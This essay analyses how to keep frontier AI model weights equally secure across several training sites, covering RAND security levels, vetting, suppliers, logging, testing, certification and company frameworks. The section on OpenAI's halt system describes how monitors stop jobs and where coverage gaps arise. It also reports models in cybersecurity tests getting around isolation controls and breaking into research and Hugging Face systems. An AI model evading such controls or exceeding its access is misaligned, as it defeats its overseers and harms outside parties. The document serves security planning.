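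The rule on escorts could be expensive for a developer with many sites. Anyone without top-level clearance, including a visiting repair technician, needs an escort who has it in the protected rooms. Suppose, with invented figures, that a site has 20 such technicians on shift at any hour and one escort can watch five of them, so the site needs four escorts at a time. Covering one position around the clock takes about 4.7 people working 36 hours a week each, so one site needs about 19 escorts and four sites need about 75. The escorts don't need to be able to read the weights, but they need the same clearance as the people who look after the weights. The developer could instead clear the technicians to the top level.

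Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can keep out agents of a leading state, because a company can check only the records it can legally access. RAND notes that capable states may train people for sensitive jobs long before choosing a target.

### Hardware, keys and logs

Both schemes call for careful suppliers, and the draft also recommends a diverse supply base. Diversity helps if an attacker has to defeat two products in a row, as with paired encryptors, but it can hurt if each site buys from a different company. If each of two suppliers has an independent 1 percent chance of shipping equipment with a flaw that exposes the weights, using one of them for every site gives the developer a 1 percent chance of losing the model. Splitting the sites between them raises the chance to about 2 percent, since a flaw in either supplier's equipment is enough. For equipment that guards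 a full copy of the weights by itself, it is safer to use the best supplier at every site, although a sabotaged part could then stop every site at once.

The draft also calls for testing a sample of AI chips before the developer accepts them. The sample has to include chips delivered to every site. If someone had tampered with 100 of the 25,000 chips bound for one site, testing 500 chips there would catch at least one of them about 87 percent of the time, assuming the test always recognizes a bad chip. Testing 500 chips at a different site would catch none of them. RAND's SL4 would go further by including an audit of the code in all hardware, but RAND describes network cards and AI chips as a particularly large gap.

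Under RAND's SL5 rule on keys, nobody can recover a lost key, so a developer training on a single campus could lose the whole model. Multi-site training makes the rule easier to accept because the other sites still have live copies. The developer would lose only data it stored nowhere else, such as an archive of old checkpoints. It would then have to send a full set of weights to the restored site, and the draft's single-facility rule would require a courier.

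Logs are harder to centralize. At SL4, they go over one-way connections to a separate network so that an intruder can't erase them. But if that network is outside the protected area, the logs count toward the cap on outgoing data. For the 2-terabyte model, RAND's example cap of 5 percent a year allows 0.27 gigabytes a day. A site with 10,000 servers that each wrote 1 megabyte of logs a day would produce 10 gigabytes, 37 times the limit. The full logs would have to stay on site, with only summaries and alerts going to the central security team. That is acceptable if the developer controls the log servers, but not if the landlord's staff do, because they would be keeping the logs used to monitor them.

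### Testing a site and cutting it off

RAND requires an accredited outside company to test a developer's systems starting at SL2. At SL3, the testers get the design, the code and an employee's login so they can test what an insider could do. They also try to enter the building. At SL4, the tests include software inside the protected area that continually tries to copy itself out to the internet. A developer with several sites has to run these tests at each one. If only the headquarters or the newest campus gets an elite team, the developer learns little about its weakest site.

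Tests are useful only if someone can act on a bad result. Both schemes deal mainly with suspending a device or a person. For multi-site training, the security chief also needs the power to remove a whole site from a run. Cutting the site's links stops new weights from arriving but leaves the copy already there, so the removal order must also require staff to destroy the site's keys or wipe its storage.

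A purely commercial decision-maker would rarely use that power. The weak site in the earlier examples had a 10 percent risk of theft per year, or about 0.2 percent per week. If a theft would cost the developer 500 million dollars, taking the site offline for a week avoids an expected loss of about 1 million dollars. At an assumed 2 dollars per chip per hour, leaving 50,000 chips idle that week costs about 17 million dollars. On these figures, a shutdown makes financial sense only if a theft would cost more than about 8 billion dollars. This helps explain why RAND's SL4 gives the security team "unreasonable" power to resist developers, product managers and executives.

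The training method also affects how willing anyone will be to remove a site. Removing one from an ordinary data-parallel run stops training until engineers divide the work among the remaining sites, while Decoupled DiLoCo can keep training without the removed site.

### A halt order that has to reach every site

OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes a control that depends on complete coverage. It is a central system that tracks research jobs in which a model is producing output, including training samples and tests, and can stop them when a safety or security concern arises. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how a halt works:

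1. Monitoring models check what the model under training is thinking and doing.
2. If they find a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time that job requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. The permission is gone, so the software refuses.

Output stops within 35 seconds of the order. The delay comes from stored permissions that haven't yet expired, and OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate. If Control Room fails, or if someone shuts it down or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service returns. According to 凤凰网, the system covers all research jobs on frontier models, and OpenAI is extending it to other research.

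The share of jobs under control is the important number, and OpenAI reports it by type of job. For a developer with several sites, every copy of the software that runs the model has to make the check. A site with an old version would keep generating output after a halt order, and the central operators might believe the job had stopped. If requests are refused by default, a site that loses contact with the center presumably has to stop work, so managers of a remote site with unreliable links would have a good reason to ask for an exemption.

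OpenAI built the system mainly to stop misbehaving models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) describes such misbehavior during internal cybersecurity tests, when its models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of its research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since begun running training without an internet connection, and jobs stop automatically if monitoring detects a model reaching the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

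The halt is less useful against a human thief, because someone who copies a checkpoint from storage doesn't need the model to produce any output. In the two-site example with full synchronization, 7 terabytes leave each site in 35 seconds, so a thief using 1 percent of this traffic would get out about half of a copy compressed 14-fold in that time. To stop a theft, the same kind of central order would have to close network connections and withdraw keys at every site.

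### Sites that can't meet the same rules

Leased buildings are probably the most common difficulty. RAND's SL3 calls for the developer or a high-end security firm, not the building's owner, to guard the machines, and it rules out sharing machines with other organizations. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how to separate shared power, cooling and fire suppression, or whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building. A tenant can settle some of this in the lease, including the right to inspect, to bring in its own guards and to destroy disks before they leave the site. The draft also calls for contractors to pass such requirements on to their subcontractors. A developer has the most bargaining power before it signs the lease and very little once a training run depends on the site.

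Security is hard to compare across sites run by rival cloud companies. A developer can't be more secure than its compute providers, but each provider has reason to keep a competitor's inspectors out of its data centers. If each provider hires its own auditor, the developer gets reports that nobody can compare. One outside team that all the providers accept could test every site against the same kind of attacker and give the developer only the results it needs.

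A foreign site may be less secure than a domestic one even with the same walls, locks and vetting, because the host government can question the staff, order the guards to stand aside or demand entry under local law. If that government is one the baseline is meant to stop, building controls can't make the site as secure as one at home. Until chips can keep the weights secret from whoever controls the building, the safest rule is to give such a site no usable copy of an unreleased model. A European developer would have the same worry about a campus in the United States. The draft also leaves open how to screen people who are not US citizens and staff at international offices.

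Legal differences matter within the United States too. Thiergart and colleagues question whether the planned monitoring is feasible in California, because of its laws on privacy and background checks, and in Illinois, which restricts the use of biometric data such as fingerprints. Many frontier developers have their main offices in California, so that state's laws affect researchers as well as local technicians.

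A developer can compensate for weaker monitoring at a site by giving fewer people access. In the earlier example, a site's 100 technicians accounted for a 0.2 percent risk of theft per year. If weaker monitoring doubled the risk from each technician, limiting access to 50 technicians would bring the total back to 0.2 percent. Both sites would then be equally resistant to theft, as a uniform baseline requires, even though their rules differ.

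Older sites may be impossible to refit. Closed shells and shielding should be part of the original design, and the draft warns that such capabilities "cannot be retrofitted on short notice." A developer could build a new hall beside the old one, or use the old site for work that doesn't need the weights. The worst option is a permanent exemption, because the records would then list the site as part of the baseline even though it could still be the weakest site for an attacker to target. If an exemption is unavoidable, it should have an end date and a named executive responsible for it.

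### Who certifies a site

Someone has to decide whether each site meets the baseline. US agencies accredit their own secure rooms under ICD 705. The draft gives that decision to the developer's chief security officer or the site's security manager, and it replaces government clearances with its own top level of vetting.

Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private self-certification "provides meaningful security assurance" compared with government accreditation, and what the answer implies for how secure the sites really are. The doubt is justified, especially for several sites. A site manager who certifies their own building may lose a bonus or delay a training run by failing it, and managers at different sites may apply different standards. A single security chief would be consistent, but would still work for the company that wants to train.

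RAND doesn't think government accreditation is necessary even at SL5, where it expects protection equivalent to that for the most sensitive classified information. But it requires outside testing at much lower security levels. The complete version of the draft is supposed to build on existing government baselines, so it may include more outside assessment than the draft's building rules suggest.

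Government accreditation would bring inspectors who have seen many secure sites and know how states attack them. But a developer may need a classified contract to get accredited, which could take a long time and would tie the developer more closely to one government. A reasonable compromise for now is to have a single outside team test all the sites and report to the developer's board, and to let a government agency read the reports. The team's fee shouldn't depend on whether the sites pass.

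### What companies and the EU have committed to

Published commitments mostly attach security requirements to models rather than sites. Twelve companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies to account. A requirement attached to a model should in principle apply at every site that holds the weights, but this leaves open how anyone would establish that two sites are equally secure.

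Jason Clinton has said that Anthropic makes no exception for cloud providers. This is the clearest public statement of uniform security from any of these companies, but it concerned models in use, not training campuses. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits, which could reveal differences between sites if the auditors visited all of them.

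OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model that reaches "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The second rule matters more for training sites, which hold the weights long before release. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice, with oversight from a board committee.

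In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit a California law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework's processes for the most serious risks apply to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models in internal use that might get around human oversight. A model still training at four sites mostly falls outside that description, so the older framework, which OpenAI calls the foundation of its approach, remains more relevant.

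Google DeepMind's and Microsoft's frameworks also call for stronger protection for the weights of models with more dangerous capabilities. Microsoft is unusual because it trains its own models and also runs sites for OpenAI. Both companies' commitments apply to those sites, and the stricter commitments should set the baseline.

The EU code comes closest to addressing sites directly. It asks companies that sign its safety chapter to state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and to keep a secure register of all devices and locations that store unreleased weights. A uniform baseline needs the same attackers to be assumed at every site and a complete list of copies. It also needs a comparison of how well each location would withstand those attackers, which the code does not ask for.

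In its October proposals, OpenAI also asked governments for laws requiring developers, companies that host models, and their customers to secure the systems they control. At a leased training site, the landlord controls physical access and the developer controls the software, so such a law would also have to specify who is responsible for the whole site.

### Cost, delay and sites that hold less

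The first argument against a uniform baseline is cost. RAND warns that cost and effort rise significantly from one security level to the next. At SL3 it expects a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the workforce, whichever is larger, and at SL4 about 100 people or more. A central team can serve several sites, but each site needs its own guards and escorts. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures at SL4 and SL5 that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture, so a developer that imposes them at every site may be paying for controls that some specialists consider unnecessary.

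Delay may be a stronger objection. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the present path, AI will likely be able to automate AI research before any developer reaches SL5. Waiting for every site to reach it would take longer still. Suppose four equal sites could reach the required level after 12, 14, 18 and 30 months. A run that has to include all four can't start for 30 months. Starting with three after 18 months gives up a quarter of the computing power but saves a year. A developer might also avoid the wait by lowering the standard to what its oldest building can meet, which would make the better sites less secure.

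These objections are convincing against a rule that covers every building a developer uses, but much weaker against one that covers only sites with a usable copy of the weights. The alternative is to sort sites into tiers by what they hold. Sites with an unreleased model would get the full baseline, sites that serve older models would get the protection those models warrant, and sites that prepare text or score answers would need no special protection for weights. RAND similarly suggests that security measures could depend on the assessed risk of each model.

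Suppose a developer has ten sites, four of which hold the weights, and reducing the annual risk of theft at one site to 0.5 percent costs $50 million a year. Covering all ten costs $500 million a year, and covering only the four costs $200 million. Those four have a combined risk of 2 percent, but the other six are still connected to them. If intruders have a 10 percent chance per year of entering each of the six, and one intrusion in 100 reaches the weights, the total risk rises only to 2.6 percent. If one in three does, as in the earlier example of a poorly separated office, the total rises to 20 percent. Tiering is clearly better in the first case and reckless in the second, so some of the $300 million saved should go into separating the tiers. The draft standard is more cautious. It allows less isolation outside the weight enclaves but applies all its requirements to every facility on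 the protected network.

A site's tier also has to match the weights it currently holds. A site that lends its idle chips to a training run for one night belongs in the top tier that night, but its building can't be upgraded that quickly. The developer would have to bar it from such runs or protect it fully all year. A model can also become more dangerous during training. If tests halfway through a run show that the model now needs SL4, and its four sites were built for SL3, the developer must stop the run, move it or accept the risk. It can avoid that choice only by building the sites to the level it expects the finished model to need.
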